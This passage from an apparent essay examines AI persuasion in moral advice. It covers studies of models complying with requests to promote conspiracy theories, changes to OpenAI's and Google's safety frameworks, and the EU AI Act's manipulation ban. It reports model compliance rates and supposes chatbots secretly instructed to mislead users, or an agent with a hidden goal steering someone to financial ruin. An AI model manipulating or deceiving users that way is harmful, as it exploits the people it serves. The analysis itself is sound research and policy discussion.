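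A better rule for moral advice might require the model to state the main consideration on the other side. The laptop advice would break this rule because it leaves out the seller's promise to his uncle, and nobody would have to decide whether breaking the promise was wrong to see that. Researchers could test the rule by giving people the same argument with and without the opposing consideration. The rule wouldn't remove all the risk, because on Holton's account even a balanced reply invites someone to reconsider a resolution when she might do better not to.

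### What models refuse and companies test

A refusal prevents persuasion, but only if the model recognises that there is something to refuse. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it complied in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 63% and refused outright in 16%. Average belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other three recent models complied between 88% and 97% of the time.

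Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the topic. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. But Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories 97% of the time.

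Eating lamb is far more ordinary than either, so these refusals wouldn't protect the vegetarian. She also asked for the advice, and the act would be wrong mainly by her own standards, which are in the model's input only if she mentions them. It also wouldn't be good for models to refuse to question anybody's norms, because someone in Huckleberry Finn's position needs to hear that his norm is mistaken.

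Much of this persuasion falls outside published policies on manipulation. Under Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, Claude should influence people through legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. An honest argument for eating the lamb could meet that standard. OpenAI's rules prohibit using its models to manipulate political views, but that prohibition doesn't cover food choices.

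OpenAI originally listed persuasion as one of four risks to track in its models, alongside cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion in April of that year. The revised framework covers only "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or are badly injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address them through its usage rules, including a ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

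Critics told Fortune that OpenAI was wrong to drop persuasion from its safety framework (Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, said persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, objects that OpenAI didn't even keep persuasion as a subject for further research. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than helping with a chemical attack.

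The defence is right that persuasion is less clear-cut. Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason for the decision, because many experiments have now measured persuasion with control groups and real behaviour. OpenAI's threshold for harm explains the decision better. A single broken promise falls far below that threshold, and even a million might not reach it, since the damage would be spread thinly and hard to count.

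Google has moved in the other direction by including a threshold for harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches this threshold, which Google calls exploratory, if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. Google DeepMind (2026) says it tests models for this, including Gemini 3 Pro, and publishes a safety report. The tests build on the company's experiments on policies, investments and food supplements. Those are useful measures of manipulation, but a model could pass all of them and still be good at persuading people to break their promises.

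### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August of that year, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers a system only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
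2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

An honest argument against the vegetarian's norm would almost certainly be legal. It might well lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, but giving her reasons that she can inspect and reject doesn't impair her ability to decide. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion.

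The case is less clear if a food company secretly instructs a chatbot to encourage meat-eating and the chatbot misleads people using only true statements. The technique might still count as manipulative. The company couldn't defend itself simply by saying it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect alone is enough to meet the second condition.

The case would probably still fail on the fourth condition, significant harm. The Act's preamble refers here to people's physical and psychological health and their financial interests. A chatbot that lies about the stock in the vegetarian's soup deceives her into a decision she would never have made, but one upsetting evening is unlikely to count as significant harm. Someone who suffers lasting distress after unknowingly breaking a religious food law would have a stronger claim. So would someone steered into a ruinous investment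 by an agent with a hidden goal, though that need not involve breaking any norm.

Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban is relevant to Radsch's worry about children. It doesn't require deception, but it too applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Consumer-protection law might cover some smaller deceptions, such as a restaurant's chatbot lying about the soup.
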